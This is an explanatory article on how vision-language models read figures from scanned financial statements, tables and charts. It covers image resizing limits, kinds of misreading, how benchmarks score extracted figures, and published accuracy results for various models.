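# Reading Charts and Financial Documents with Vision Models: Errors, Consequences and Checks

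## From page image to number: how vision models read, and where errors enter

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. Banks, investors, accountants and auditors use these models to extract figures from annual reports, scanned statements, tables and charts, which analysts otherwise do by hand. A loan file can run to hundreds of pages, from which the lender needs perhaps a dozen numbers. Those numbers have to be exact, or nearly so, because people put them straight into ratios, valuations and audit tests. A misreading is any output figure that differs in value, sign, unit, period or subject from what the page shows.

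Take an invented borrower, a private company that has applied for a loan and sent the bank a scan of its income statement:

| In thousands | This year | Prior year |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 812,400 | 760,000 |
| Costs | (692,400) | (658,000) |
| EBITDA | 120,000 | 102,000 |

EBITDA is earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, a rough measure of what a business earns from its operations. Accountants put brackets around negative amounts, so the bracketed costs are subtracted from revenue. The words "in thousands" give the unit scale, the multiplier for every amount in the table, so this year's EBITDA is 120 million.

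### Three routes from a filing to a figure

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns an image of text into machine-readable characters. A conventional OCR pipeline finds the blocks of text on a page, recognises the characters in each block and arranges the text in reading order. A text-only language model then extracts figures such as revenue or EBITDA. OCR can handle very large images. Google Cloud's *Supported image formats and dimensions* gives a limit of 75 million pixels for OCR, about twenty times the size of a US letter page at 200 dots per inch. The pipeline's weak point is the handover to the text model, which never receives the image. The text model therefore cannot recover a bracket that the recogniser dropped, and if the recogniser runs two columns together, the text model may match figures to the wrong years.

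On the direct route, a vision-language model takes the page image and writes the number itself. It can use the layout, including the column headings above the numbers, but it can also more easily write something that is not on the page. *FINCRITICALED* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds of system on 859 pages from financial documents and found that they failed in different ways. OCR-specialised systems made fixed, repetitive errors, such as "transfessor" for "transferor". Some weaker general models finished a sentence with earlier text that began similarly. The repetitive errors are presumably easier to find and correct.

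These two routes now overlap. MinerU2.5, which the study classifies as an OCR pipeline, is a small vision-language model. When a PDF has a text layer, which a plain scan lacks, some services pass that text to the model along with the page image, as Google's *Media resolution* describes for several of its settings.

The tagged route uses XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), a standard for tagging reported figures so that software can read them without interpreting an image. Inline XBRL, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) now requires, puts the tags inside the document that people read. If the borrower were a listed company, the tag around 812,400 would record the concept (revenue), the company, the period, the currency and the scale, and software would multiply by a thousand without finding the words "in thousands" at the top of the table.

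Tags help language models too. According to the SEC staff's *Semi-Annual Report to Congress Regarding Public and Internal Use of Machine-Readable Data* (2026), studies have found lower error rates when models receive structured data instead of HTML or unstructured data. A scan puts a model at a further disadvantage because, unlike HTML, it doesn't store characters as text. Tags can still be wrong, since people at the company or its filing agent apply them. The previous edition of the report (2025) mentions letters from SEC staff to individual companies about their tagging.

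There is little reason to read the page image where good tags exist, but many documents have none. Of the 55 SEC forms, schedules and statements that the 2026 edition counts, 12 require no tagged data and 43 require some, though this can be very little. For Form 8-K, which companies use to announce current events, the SEC's *Inline XBRL* lists only the cover page and certain revised financial statements. Companies also attach investor slide decks to this form, and the tagging rule does not cover the charts, maps and single-number tiles in them. *BEAR-Bench* (Chubarova, Kuleshova and colleagues, 2026) drew part of its test material from such decks. The rule does not cover most charts elsewhere either. The requirement for annual reports centres on the cover page and the financial statements with their notes and schedules, so a bar chart in the management commentary is included only as an untagged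 picture.

Private companies in the United States generally file no accounts with the SEC. In the United Kingdom they file with the registrar, Companies House, and ICAEW's *Annual accounts filing* (2021) reports that 88.4 per cent of annual accounts arrived electronically in 2020/21. Electronic accounts are not necessarily tagged, and Companies House's *How iXBRL is shaping our digital future* (2020) still describes tagged accounts as something the registrar would like to see. Lenders also usually want more recent figures than the registry holds, and borrowers send those as PDFs or scans.

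### The direct route, step by step

First, software renders the page as a grid of pixels. He and colleagues rendered pages at 300 dots per inch. A bank working from a scan is limited to the resolution the scanner operator chose, and must also deal with any tilt, smudges and JPEG compression. Anthropic's *Vision*, the guide to image input for the company's Claude models, warns that heavy JPEG compression can make text hard to read, especially when an image has been compressed several times.

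Next, the service that runs the model shrinks any image above its size limit. This can remove much of the detail in small print, and most users never notice it. A typographic point is 1/72 of an inch, and a printed digit is about 0.7 times as tall as its nominal type size. At 200 dots per inch, an 8-point digit is therefore 8/72 × 0.7 × 200, or about 16 pixels high. If the service halves the image's width and height, the digit is only about 8 pixels high, and a 0 looks very similar to a 9. A decimal point shrinks from roughly two pixels across to one, and the stroke of a bracket can become thinner than a pixel and blur into a faint grey smear.

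How much a page shrinks depends on the model and its settings. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* works through an A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch, 1,075 by 1,520 pixels. Both sides are under the 1,568-pixel limit for older Claude models, but the service shrinks the page to 924 by 1,307 anyway, because a second limit, on the total area, takes effect first. OpenAI's *Images and vision* sets out similar rules for the GPT models. Applying the limits published as of December 2026 to a letter page scanned at 200 dots per inch (1,700 by 2,200 pixels) gives the following:

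| Model and setting | Main limit | Page after resizing | 8-point digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, "original" (the default) | 30,000 patches of 32 × 32 pixels | unchanged | 16 pixels |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 4,784 patches of 28 × 28 pixels | 1,688 × 2,184 | 15 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | 2,500 patches of 32 × 32 pixels | about 1,380 × 1,790 | 13 pixels |
| Claude models before 4.7 | 1,568 patches of 28 × 28 pixels | 952 × 1,232 | 9 pixels |
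| GPT-4o and GPT-5, "high" | shorter side 768 pixels | about 768 × 990 | 7 pixels |

The newest models receive a page at nearly its scanned resolution. Models from a year or two ago received it at about half that resolution in each direction, which affects how older test results should be read. When a whole page was sent to GPT-4o, its digits arrived about seven pixels high, however sharp the original. Small, cheap models took longer to catch up. Under the limits in the June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Images and vision*, models such as GPT-5.4 mini received a page-shaped image of 1,800 by 2,400 pixels at 1,056 by 1,408.

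Google states its limits in tokens, the units in which a model takes in text and images. By default, Gemini 4 allots at most 1,120 tokens to an image and 560 to a PDF page. Pages in the benchmark by Chubarova and colleagues average about 2,740 characters, so each token must cover roughly five characters of a typical PDF page. The current Claude limit allows more than one token per character for the same page. Tokens in different models may carry different amounts of information, so this does not show that Gemini reads less accurately. Google says that quality on ordinary documents typically levels off at 560 tokens and that a higher setting rarely improves the transcription. It has not published measurements to support this, but the advice is a reason not to assume that more pixels always help.

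Cropping gets around the limit. A strip of 1,500 by 700 pixels, cut from the 200-dot scan around a single table, stays at full size even under the older Claude limit. But a tight crop can cut off the line that reads "in thousands", and Anthropic advises against cropping out context just to enlarge the text. Users who upload a whole PDF cannot control the size of the page images, because Anthropic creates them on its own servers. For single images, users can set the service to reject an oversized picture instead of shrinking it without notice.

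After resizing, the software cuts the image into the square patches that the table counts. On a page at 200 dots per inch, a patch of 28 pixels covers about two and a half 8-point digits on one line. On the halved page, it covers about five digits across and two lines down, so one patch contains parts of two rows of a table, such as revenue and costs.

A neural network trained on images, called the encoder, then converts each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers that describes the patch and some of its surroundings. From here on the model works with these vectors, so it has no stored string "120,000" to look up and copy.

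Finally, the model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, based on the image vectors, the question and the answer so far, and the software picks one. A long figure usually takes several tokens. When the digits are blurred, the choice depends less on the image and more on which digits are likely in that context. The result is a plausible figure in the right format, and nothing in the output distinguishes it from one read from clear digits. A practitioner interviewed for *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* (He, Peng and colleagues, 2026) described a common symptom in tables taken from charts, where the model repeats one value down several consecutive cells.

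### Four operations, and an error of each kind

Extracting a number from a document can involve four different operations. It helps to distinguish them because a fix for errors in one may not help with another.

Copying means reproducing the characters on the page. If the model writes this year's EBITDA of 120,000 as 129,000, it has misread one digit and overstated earnings by 7.5 per cent. If it drops the brackets around the costs and writes 692,400, the digits are correct but a negative number has become positive. A spreadsheet that adds the two lines to get EBITDA then gives 1,504,800.

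Binding means attaching the number to its row, column, period, company and unit. For example, a model might report this year's EBITDA as 102,000, a number it copied correctly but from the wrong column, making the borrower look 15 per cent less profitable than it is. Missing the unit scale is also a binding error, as when the model reports 120,000 instead of 120 million. A quick look at the page won't catch binding errors, because the reviewer searches for 102,000 and finds it. Binding errors also occur in charts. OpenAI warns that its models may struggle with graphs in which colours or line styles vary, and a model that confuses the dashed line with the dotted one attributes one product's sales to another.

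Estimating comes in when a chart has no printed values. Say the borrower also sends a slide with a bar for each year's EBITDA and a vertical axis running from 0 to 150,000. The reader has to find the top of the bar and convert its height into a value:

$$v = v_0 + \frac{y - y_0}{y_1 - y_0}\,(v_1 - v_0)$$

Here $y$ is the height of the mark, and $y_0$ and $y_1$ are the heights of two axis labels with values $v_0$ and $v_1$. If an axis from 0 to 150,000 is 300 pixels tall, each pixel represents 500, and a bar 240 pixels tall has a value of 120,000. A model that places the top of that bar six pixels too high reports 123,000. Stacked bars are more prone to error because the value of an upper segment is the difference between two heights, and the model can misplace both.

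He, Peng and colleagues call rebuilding the table behind a chart "chart data extraction", and they split it into recovering the table's structure and recovering its values. They report that current models mostly get the structure right but have much more trouble with the values. The people they interviewed could easily tell when a row was missing but had no ready way to tell whether 123,000 should have been 120,000.

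The last operation is calculation. EBITDA grew from 102,000 to 120,000, which is 17.6 per cent. A model that reads both figures correctly but divides the increase by this year's figure instead of last year's gets 15.0 per cent. A model that can run code may use it for the arithmetic, which prevents slips in multiplication and division, but the model can still choose the wrong formula. Code also doesn't correct a misread input. If the model reads 120,000 as 129,000, a correct calculation gives growth of 26.5 per cent.

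### How tests score a figure, and what each score misses

Exact match counts an output as right only if it equals the reference answer, usually after the test standardizes spacing and capitalization. It suits printed figures, but the results depend heavily on the matching rules. *FINCRITICALED* (He et al.) counts "1,200" as wrong where the page has "(1,200)", which is the right rule for accounts because parentheses mark a negative number. It also rejects "25700" for "25,700", although the missing comma wouldn't matter to a lender. Exact match also ignores the size of an error, so if the correct answer is 120,000, then 120,001 and 12 are equally wrong.

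That benchmark's rules have a more serious gap. The system transcribes the whole page, and the scoring procedure then searches the transcript for each expected figure. It uses surrounding text only to choose between several occurrences of a figure, and it accepts an exact match even when the context is doubtful. If a transcript swapped the borrower's two columns, it would still contain both 120,000 and 102,000, and both could pass. A test that asks for a named field, such as this year's EBITDA, and compares the single answer with the expected figure catches this kind of binding error.

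Tolerance is the largest deviation from the true value that a test still counts as correct. At 5 per cent, an output $\hat{x}$ passes if $|\hat{x} - x| \le 0.05\,|x|$, so for the borrower's EBITDA of 120,000, anything from 114,000 to 126,000 passes, including the estimate of 123,000. That is sensible for an unlabelled bar, where nobody could read the exact value, but on printed figures it hides real errors. If a model reads revenue of 812,400 as 842,400, the result is only 3.7 per cent off and passes, but subtracting the correct costs gives an EBITDA of 150,000, a quarter too high. The problem is worst for years, because 2024 is within 0.05 per cent of 2025.

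Text-overlap scores compare the whole transcript with the whole reference. ROUGE-1 measures how many single words the two share, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order. Edit distance counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, usually divided by the text's length. These scores treat a digit like any other character and a number like any other word. On a page of 2,740 characters, writing 129,000 for 120,000 changes the edit distance by less than 0.04 percentage points.

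| Misreading | Exact match | 5% tolerance | Text overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong digit: 129,000 for 120,000 | caught | caught | barely moves |
| Lost bracket: 692,400 for (692,400) | caught if the reference keeps the sign | caught if the test compares signed values | barely moves |
| Wrong column: 102,000 for 120,000 | caught if the test asks for a named field | caught if the test asks for a named field | ROUGE-1 unchanged if the page still holds both figures |
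| Missed unit scale: 120,000 for 120 million | missed if the reference is the bare "120,000" | missed if the reference is the bare "120,000" | unchanged, or a word or two |

Word-overlap scores can rank systems in the wrong order. In the *FINCRITICALED* tests without outside OCR, Qwen3.5-397B scored slightly higher than Llama 4 Maverick on ROUGE-1, at 98.12 per cent against 98.00. But Llama 4 Maverick preserved a larger share of the financial facts, by more than seven percentage points.

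## Tests of copying figures from scanned pages and tables

Word overlap can hide wrong figures, so a test of copying has to check each figure individually, as *FINCRITICALED* by He and colleagues does. Four annotators with backgrounds in finance, accounting and computing spent more than 150 hours marking 9,481 facts on its 859 pages, about eleven per page. They marked 2,930 numbers, 1,144 dates and periods, 881 monetary units, 3,142 reporting entities (mostly company names) and 1,384 financial concepts such as "net income". Agreement between the annotators was 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

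In early 2026 the team gave the page images to 13 systems and asked each for a transcript in HTML. The score is the share of marked facts that the transcript preserves. A fact fails if its sign, decimal point, unit scale, period or company changes. The commercial models worked without outside OCR. Nine of the 13 scored as follows, in per cent:

| System | Word overlap (ROUGE-1) | Numbers | Monetary units | All facts |
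|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.84 | 98.59 | 97.06 | 97.23 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98.00 | 97.77 | 97.65 | 96.92 |
| GLM-OCR | 95.10 | 93.24 | 88.89 | 96.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.81 | 97.24 | 97.65 | 96.74 |
| MinerU2.5 | 95.71 | 98.76 | 54.05 | 94.64 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 98.12 | 87.72 | 86.14 | 89.70 |
| GPT-5 | 91.81 | 66.83 | 92.35 | 81.65 |
| GPT-4o | 90.40 | 59.56 | 81.92 | 71.68 |
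| Gemma 3n | 83.49 | 52.65 | 64.71 | 65.68 |

MinerU2.5 is the clearest example of a system that scored well on text overlap but still got facts wrong. It had a ROUGE-1 score of 95.71 per cent and copied numbers better than any other system in the test, but it kept only 54.05 per cent of the monetary units. That figure combines currency symbols with words such as "thousand" and "million", so it doesn't show which were lost. The harm depends on which they were, because a lender who knows the currency can do without the dollar sign but not without the unit scale.

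He and colleagues conclude that numbers and monetary units are the facts most prone to error. This holds for the weaker models in the table but not for the best general ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B copied 97 to 99 per cent of numbers correctly and did worst on reporting entities, at 93 to 94 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still miscopied or missed about one number in 70.

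One wrong digit can spoil an otherwise good transcript, which is why *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) objects to character and word error rates. In *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), a test of 58 models on general documents, the small specialised model GLM-OCR copied the total on a bill of lading (a receipt for shipped goods) as USD 420,370.00 instead of USD 426,370.00. It copied the amount in words correctly, so comparing the two would have revealed the error.

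### Missing figures and wrong figures

GPT-5's 81.65 per cent looks like a high rate of misreading, but most of the loss is text that GPT-5 never wrote. He and colleagues report how many facts were absent from the transcripts of several models. Subtracting those from all failed facts leaves the ones that were present but wrong:

| System and facts | Failed (%) | Missing (%) | Present but wrong (%) |
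|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all facts | 28.32 | 23.12 | 5.20 |
| GPT-4o, numbers | 40.44 | 31.35 | 9.09 |
| GPT-5, all facts | 18.35 | 13.41 | 4.94 |
| GPT-5, numbers | 33.17 | 24.00 | 9.17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, all facts | 3.08 | 1.76 | 1.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, all facts | 2.77 | 1.73 | 1.04 |

Nearly three quarters of GPT-5's failures were omissions. It got about 94 per cent of the facts it wrote right, compared with 99 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5 still made more outright errors, but this gap is much smaller than the gap between the headline scores.

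He and colleagues inspected the output by hand and often found HTML that broke off early. Making the output limit much larger did not fix the problem. They suggest that GPT-5 may be cautious with long and potentially sensitive financial pages, but they offer no experiment to support this.

For a lender, a missing figure is usually safer than a wrong one, because an empty EBITDA field is much easier to notice than a wrong digit. Omissions are more dangerous when nobody knows to expect the missing information, such as a note about a debt that the borrower has guaranteed.

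The split is approximate. A language model decided whether a damaged figure was still recognisable, and it may have counted some badly misread numbers as missing. The subtraction also assumes that the scores were calculated by dividing by the number of all marked facts, as in the paper's formula. The judging model's instructions define accuracy differently, dividing only by the number of facts it found.

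### Errors per page

Financial experts reviewed 306 of the transcripts, about 50 pages from each of six systems. They recorded a critical error if at least one marked fact on the page was wrong. Errors elsewhere, such as in punctuation or narrative text, counted as non-critical.

| System | Pages with a critical error (%) | Pages with no error at all (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.7 | 49.0 |
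| DeepSeek-OCR | 17.6 | 13.7 |
| MinerU2.5 | 23.5 | 32.4 |
| GPT-4o | 52.9 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5 | 58.0 | 12.0 |
| Gemma 3n | 74.5 | 7.8 |

Llama 4 Maverick preserved 96.92 per cent of facts but made a critical error on about one page in six. The sample of 51 pages is too small to rank the top three models, because a measured rate of 15.7 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 8 to 28 per cent. The gap between those three and the GPT models is too large to be due to chance. DeepSeek-OCR made at least one error on 86 per cent of its pages, but most of those pages had no critical error, so a reviewer who went by the general look of its transcripts would judge it too harshly.

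Pages that mix tables with running text were the hardest. Gemma 3n made a critical error on all of them, and GPT-4o and GPT-5 did so on 80 to 100 per cent, depending on the page's complexity. An income statement followed by commentary would be one such page. Tables on their own were generally easier if the layout was simple. On pages of text alone, DeepSeek-OCR's critical error rate rose from zero for plain prose to 23.1 per cent for prose with headings and figures, and MinerU2.5's rose from zero to 38.5 per cent. Those two percentages match three and five pages out of 13, which would be too small a sample to give precise rates.

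The repetitive misspellings, such as "transfessor", came from DeepSeek-OCR and MinerU2.5, which also had recurring trouble with dashes and spacing. The general models were less predictable:

- GPT-4o turned a principal amount of $21,429,000 into $21,829,000. In the same table it changed the row label "Certificate rate" to "Interest rate", which He and colleagues attribute to the row below, "Interest paid".
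- Llama models put a correct entry under the wrong heading on SEC Form 4, where company insiders report their share dealings. This is a binding error.
- Gemma 3n and GPT-4o were the models that sometimes finished a sentence with earlier text.
- GPT-5 left out a whole paragraph that contained marked facts.

A list of known misspellings could correct many of the repetitive errors but none of these. The principal amount is off by less than 2 per cent, so it would pass even a test with a 5 per cent tolerance.

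### Who marks the answers, and against what

GPT-4o judged all the *FINCRITICALED* transcripts, including its own. Software first listed the marked facts, each with 40 characters of text from either side. GPT-4o then decided whether each fact appeared in the transcript and matched. Finally, software replaced GPT-4o's decision with a match wherever the two strings were identical after it had removed commas, currency symbols and trailing full stops. This partly contradicts the instruction to reject a number with a missing comma, but does no harm. It is less clear whether the software also removed brackets. That would be a bigger problem, because "1,200" would be accepted as a match for "(1,200)".

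A human expert checked the judge on 45 transcripts and agreed with it on 95 per cent of them. This is a strict measure, since disagreeing about a single fact counted as disagreeing on the whole transcript. But the team reached this figure after revising the judge's instructions three times, and all 45 transcripts came from PP-OCRv5 (a conventional OCR pipeline), GPT-4o and GPT-5. The check didn't cover the nearly perfect transcripts of the leading models, where a judge has to spot rare and small errors.

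MinerU2.5's monetary-unit score of 54.05 per cent cannot be based on all 881 facts, because 476 correct facts would give 54.03 per cent and 477 would give 54.14. The scores of eight of the 13 systems fit a total of 170 exactly, which suggests that the scoring covered only part of the marked units. If so, Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 97.06 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 97.65, differ by a single unit. MinerU2.5 would still be well behind, but the order of systems with such close scores would not be reliable.

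The reference text can distort a score even more than the judge. Peng, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *MULTIFINBEN*, tested 21 models on 36 financial datasets, four of which require the transcription of page images into HTML. GPT-4o's ROUGE-1 scores on those four were:

| Pages | Number | GPT-4o (ROUGE-1, %) |
|---|---|---|
| English, SEC filings | 7,961 | 21.38 |
| Japanese, white papers of the financial regulator | 17,586 | 21.63 |
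| Greek, annual company filings | 6,533 | 41.86 |
| Spanish, Peruvian regulatory documents | 12,819 | 78.55 |

GPT-4o scored almost four times as high on Spanish as on English, probably because of how Peng and colleagues built the English reference text rather than because it reads English poorly. On *FINCRITICALED*, whose pages also come largely from SEC filings, it scored 90.40 per cent on the same measure. To build the English reference text, Peng and colleagues rendered pages from HTML, ran OCR on the images, and used a language model to find the HTML passage closest in meaning to the OCR text. If the matched passage covers only part of the page, or includes text from the next, a perfect transcript gets a low score. For the other three languages, OCR software produced the reference text. The researchers removed pages with too many OCR errors, but scores on the remaining pages still measure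 agreement with OCR software. None of the four scores is a good guide to how often GPT-4o misreads a figure.

Sometimes people can't agree on the right transcript either. *When Ink Meets Pixel* (2026) covers 216 financial documents with handwritten corrections, where the correct transcript is what the person who made the corrections intended. Two annotators transcribed every document, and their texts had an average similarity of only 0.77, where 1 means identical. The test uses F1, which combines the share of the output that is right with the share of the reference recovered. GPT-4o had the highest F1 of any off-the-shelf model, 0.81, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was near the bottom with 0.60. Their positions are almost reversed on *FINCRITICALED*. A lender whose borrowers amend statements by hand therefore can't choose a model from its scores on clean pages.

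### Fixed forms and fine-tuning

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues at the insurer John Hancock asked eleven systems for the payee, amount, date and bank on 750 synthetic US bank cheques, rather than for whole transcripts. GPT-5 had the highest F1 score of the commercial systems (0.928), but it got all four fields right on only 41.7 per cent of cheques. GPT-4.1, working from the image, did so on 45.4 per cent.

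The five commercial systems did worse on dates than on amounts. Four had an F1 of at least 0.96 on amounts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.87. F1 on dates ranged from 0.47 to 0.80 across the five. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 304 correct dates and 686 wrong ones because it listed every string on the cheque that looked like a date. It could read the dates but failed to pick the one that belonged in the field. Patel and colleagues tried five changes to the prompt and the image setting on GPT-4.1, including worked examples and an instruction about the date format. The model's accuracy on dates rose only from about 79 to 81 per cent.

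The smallest open models repeated a value such as "123.0" until they reached their output limit. Medium-sized ones misspelled payees' names, writing "Zachary Villages" for "Zachary Villegas".

The team then fine-tuned five open models, which means training them further on examples of the task, here 2,998 synthetic cheques. All five improved. The last column shows what happened when the researchers gave four of the trained models 400 Indian-style cheques from a public dataset:

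| Model | F1 before | F1 after | F1 after, on unfamiliar cheques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.921 | 0.985 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.847 | 0.983 | 0.593 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 0.504 | 0.906 | 0.788 |
| SmolVLM-500M | 0.000 | 0.854 | 0.001 |
| SmolVLM2-256M | 0.000 | 0.726 | 0.000 |

After training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B got all four fields right on 88.9 per cent of cheques, up from 50.7 per cent, and had learned to copy the relevant date. But Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrote "06/05/2024" as the date on all 400 cheques with a new layout. Every cheque in its training set was from 2024, and on the new layout it stopped using the image for that field. A format check would have accepted all 400 answers, because "06/05/2024" is a valid date in the requested format.

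A second task used synthetic insurance applications with 36 fields. After fine-tuning, both Qwen models read 92.7 per cent of fields correctly, against 76.8 per cent for GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning. Patel and colleagues found that nearly all of the lead of a smaller fine-tuned model, SmolVLM-500M, over GPT-4.1 came from nine tick-box fields, where it scored 99 per cent and GPT-4.1 scored 48. On the 22 fields of names, dates, salaries and similar text, the two were within a point of each other. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the model the conventions of the form more than it improved its reading of characters. That is valuable to a bank that processes one form in large volumes, but it should help less with financial statements from hundreds of borrowers, each with its own layout.

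Other work from 2026 also reports gains from training on financial documents. In *When Ink Meets Pixel*, training raised the F1 of a Qwen2.5-VL-7B model from 0.65 to 0.83. *FinixDoc* (2026) reports a score of 93.19 for its own trained model on clean digital financial documents, against 86.28 for GLM-OCR, which does extremely well on a general benchmark. One reason for such gaps, according to *SAVIOR* (2026), is that invoices, receipts and statements contain visual elements that are rare in most models' training data. *When Ink Meets Pixel* and *FinixDoc* each evaluated a trained model on a test built by the same team, so the gains may be smaller on documents chosen by others.

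### Real scans, real accounts and newer models

Many of the pages in these tests were never scanned. He and colleagues rendered theirs from HTML in a web browser, so the pages are straight, evenly lit and free of smudges. *MULTIFINBEN* rendered many of its English pages the same way, and the cheques are synthetic. Results on a bank's own scans are likely to be worse, though perhaps not by much for recent systems. The survey *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) gives scores for general documents recaptured under different conditions. PP-StructureV3, a conventional pipeline, dropped from 84.68 on flat scans to 37.98 on skewed pages. GLM-OCR dropped from 92.67 to 85.39, and the newer PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 only from 94.74 to 92.66. These scores cover the whole page, so a small drop could still mean several wrong digits.

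*FINCRITICALED* also tests models mainly on contracts, which are not what lenders mostly read. Of its 859 pages, 637 come from legal documents such as merger agreements, credit agreements and bond contracts, and only 44 are formal financial statements, so the overall score mainly reflects accuracy on contracts. An income statement has far more numbers per page and fewer company names, so a model's accuracy on numbers is a better guide to its performance on income statements than its accuracy on all facts.

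No published test of copying from financial pages appears to cover GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. *When Ink Meets Pixel* came out in November 2026, but the only commercial models it tests are GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Gemini 2.5. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* tests some newer models, but on general documents. One of them, GLM-5.3-Flash, beat GLM-OCR on all four components of the test, which are text, formulas, tables and reading order.

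The newest models probably copy figures better than the scores above suggest. GPT-6 Astra, for example, receives pages at a much higher resolution than GPT-4o and GPT-5 did. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 also worked from heavily reduced pages and still copied nearly all the numbers correctly, so resolution probably doesn't explain all of the GPT models' errors. Sharper images should reduce the number of wrong digits, but there is less reason to expect them to prevent transcripts from breaking off halfway down the page.

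## Tests of reading values from charts

A chart can show the same figures as a table without printing them. If the borrower's slide has "102,000" written above last year's EBITDA bar, a model can treat the chart like a table, copying the number and matching it to the right bar. Without the label, the model must measure the bar against the axis.

### Measuring a bar

On the borrower's slide, a 300-pixel axis runs from 0 to 150,000, so each pixel is worth 500. Last year's bar is 204 pixels tall, which gives 102,000. To get this value, the reader has to locate the top of the bar and the two ends of the axis. If each location can be off by up to $e$ pixels, the value can be off by up to about $2e$ times the value of one pixel, because the reader can misplace the bar by $e$ pixels and the scale beside it by another $e$. A reader who is accurate to two pixels therefore gets a value between 100,000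 and 104,000. This is within about 2 per cent of 102,000, which is good enough for many purposes.

The margin of error grows when the lender compares two bars. With the same two-pixel accuracy, the lender could calculate EBITDA growth as anything from 15.4 to 20.0 per cent, when the true figure is 17.6 per cent. If the service halves the image's width and height before the model receives it, each pixel represents 1,000 and a two-pixel error changes the reading by twice as much.

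Reading by proportion also works only on a linear axis. On a logarithmic axis, which is common in long-run charts of share prices, the point halfway between 10 and 100 is about 32. A reader who treats the axis as linear gets 55.

### ChartQA and the 2024 slide-deck study

ChartQA, a widely used test from 2022, pairs real bar, line and pie charts with questions, some written by people and some generated by software. It no longer separates the best models. *Chartography* (Garre, Mutty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet generation largely solved it and that current ones score around 90 per cent. It also notes that such tests mostly take their answers from printed labels or accept anything within a fixed percentage, so a model can score well with little measuring. ChartBench, a test from 2023, had already found that models did much worse on charts without printed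 labels.

*Chat BCG* (Singh, Balian and Martinelli, 2024) used charts from business slide decks, which are closer to what a borrower sends. On 15 charts with printed values, GPT-4o answered 84 per cent of 71 questions correctly and Gemini 1.5 Flash 86 per cent. GPT-4o read a 3 as an 8 on one low-resolution chart. On another, with eight panels of health statistics, it gave Japan's diabetes rate when asked for the country's obesity rate, a binding error. At least one of the marked errors is debatable. Both models answered −97 (in millions of dollars) when asked for "the deduction for investing activities", and the researchers counted this as wrong because their reference answer was 97.

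On 16 charts without printed values, the average error was 55 per cent for GPT-4o and 53 per cent for Gemini. A few charts with very large errors raised these averages, and on the median chart both models were off by about a third. GPT-4o's average error was 177 per cent on a bubble chart but only 7 per cent on a simple line chart. Percentage errors can also be very large when the true value is small. In one chart, GPT-4o read funding of 100 million dollars as 0.5 million, an error of 99.5 per cent, although the difference was less than 7 per cent of the 1,500 million shown for a later year.

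People supplied the reference answers for the unlabelled charts by reading them, and Singh and colleagues estimate that such readings are off by 10 to 20 per cent. But an error of a third is too large to come from the reference answers, and these two models could not have given a lender usable figures from unlabelled slides.

### How large the errors are without labels

To measure the effect of labels, He, Peng and colleagues drew 50 charts twice, once with printed values and once without, and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for the numbers. When the model filled in a whole table at once, its average error was 1.3 per cent with labels and 7.2 per cent without. Asking for one value at a time didn't reduce the errors, which were 1.8 and 7.4 per cent.

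They then built a larger test of 3,600 charts without labels, holding 33,757 values. About a fifth of the charts are real and the rest synthetic. Each model received an empty table with the headings already in place and had to fill in the numbers. To keep small values from dominating, the researchers divided each error by the largest value in the chart. The average errors, in per cent, were:

| Model | Bar | Line | Pie | Scatter | Radar | All |
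|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V | 3.83 | 5.56 | 9.24 | 4.79 | 13.03 | 5.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.78 | 4.35 | 11.58 | 2.63 | 28.01 | 6.72 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.53 | 6.43 | 4.59 | 5.77 | 8.83 | 7.49 |
| GPT-4o | 13.87 | 9.53 | 11.35 | 7.61 | 39.65 | 13.38 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 13.72 | 22.40 | 14.64 | 8.18 | 25.47 | 16.01 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, after training | 5.66 | 7.93 | 5.73 | 0.85 | 3.21 | 4.87 |

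On the borrower's chart, where the tallest bar is 120,000, Gemini's error of 3.78 per cent would be about 4,500. That is more than twice the worst-case error of someone who measures to within two pixels, so Gemini was reading less accurately than the chart allows.

The last row is a small open model that the team trained in two stages, first to locate single points on an axis and then to fill in whole tables. It has the lowest overall error, but much of its lead comes from radar charts, which plot values along spokes from a centre and are rare in accounts. Gemini 2.5 Flash was more accurate on bar and line charts, which lenders see far more often. Part of the gain from training also comes from better formatting. Before training, about one in ten of the model's tables had the wrong shape or could not be read by the scoring software, which then counted every value in the table as 100 per cent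 wrong. These tables probably account for more than half of the model's original error of 16.01.

Several of the recurring failures matter for financial charts. The models tended to smooth over sudden spikes and drops in a line, which are often what an analyst is looking for. When a bar had zero height, such as for a year with no dividend, the models often got that value and the ones after it wrong. When the axis labels were above about 100,000, they often miscounted the digits, which can make a value ten times too large or too small. Values near the end of a table were also less accurate than those near the start.

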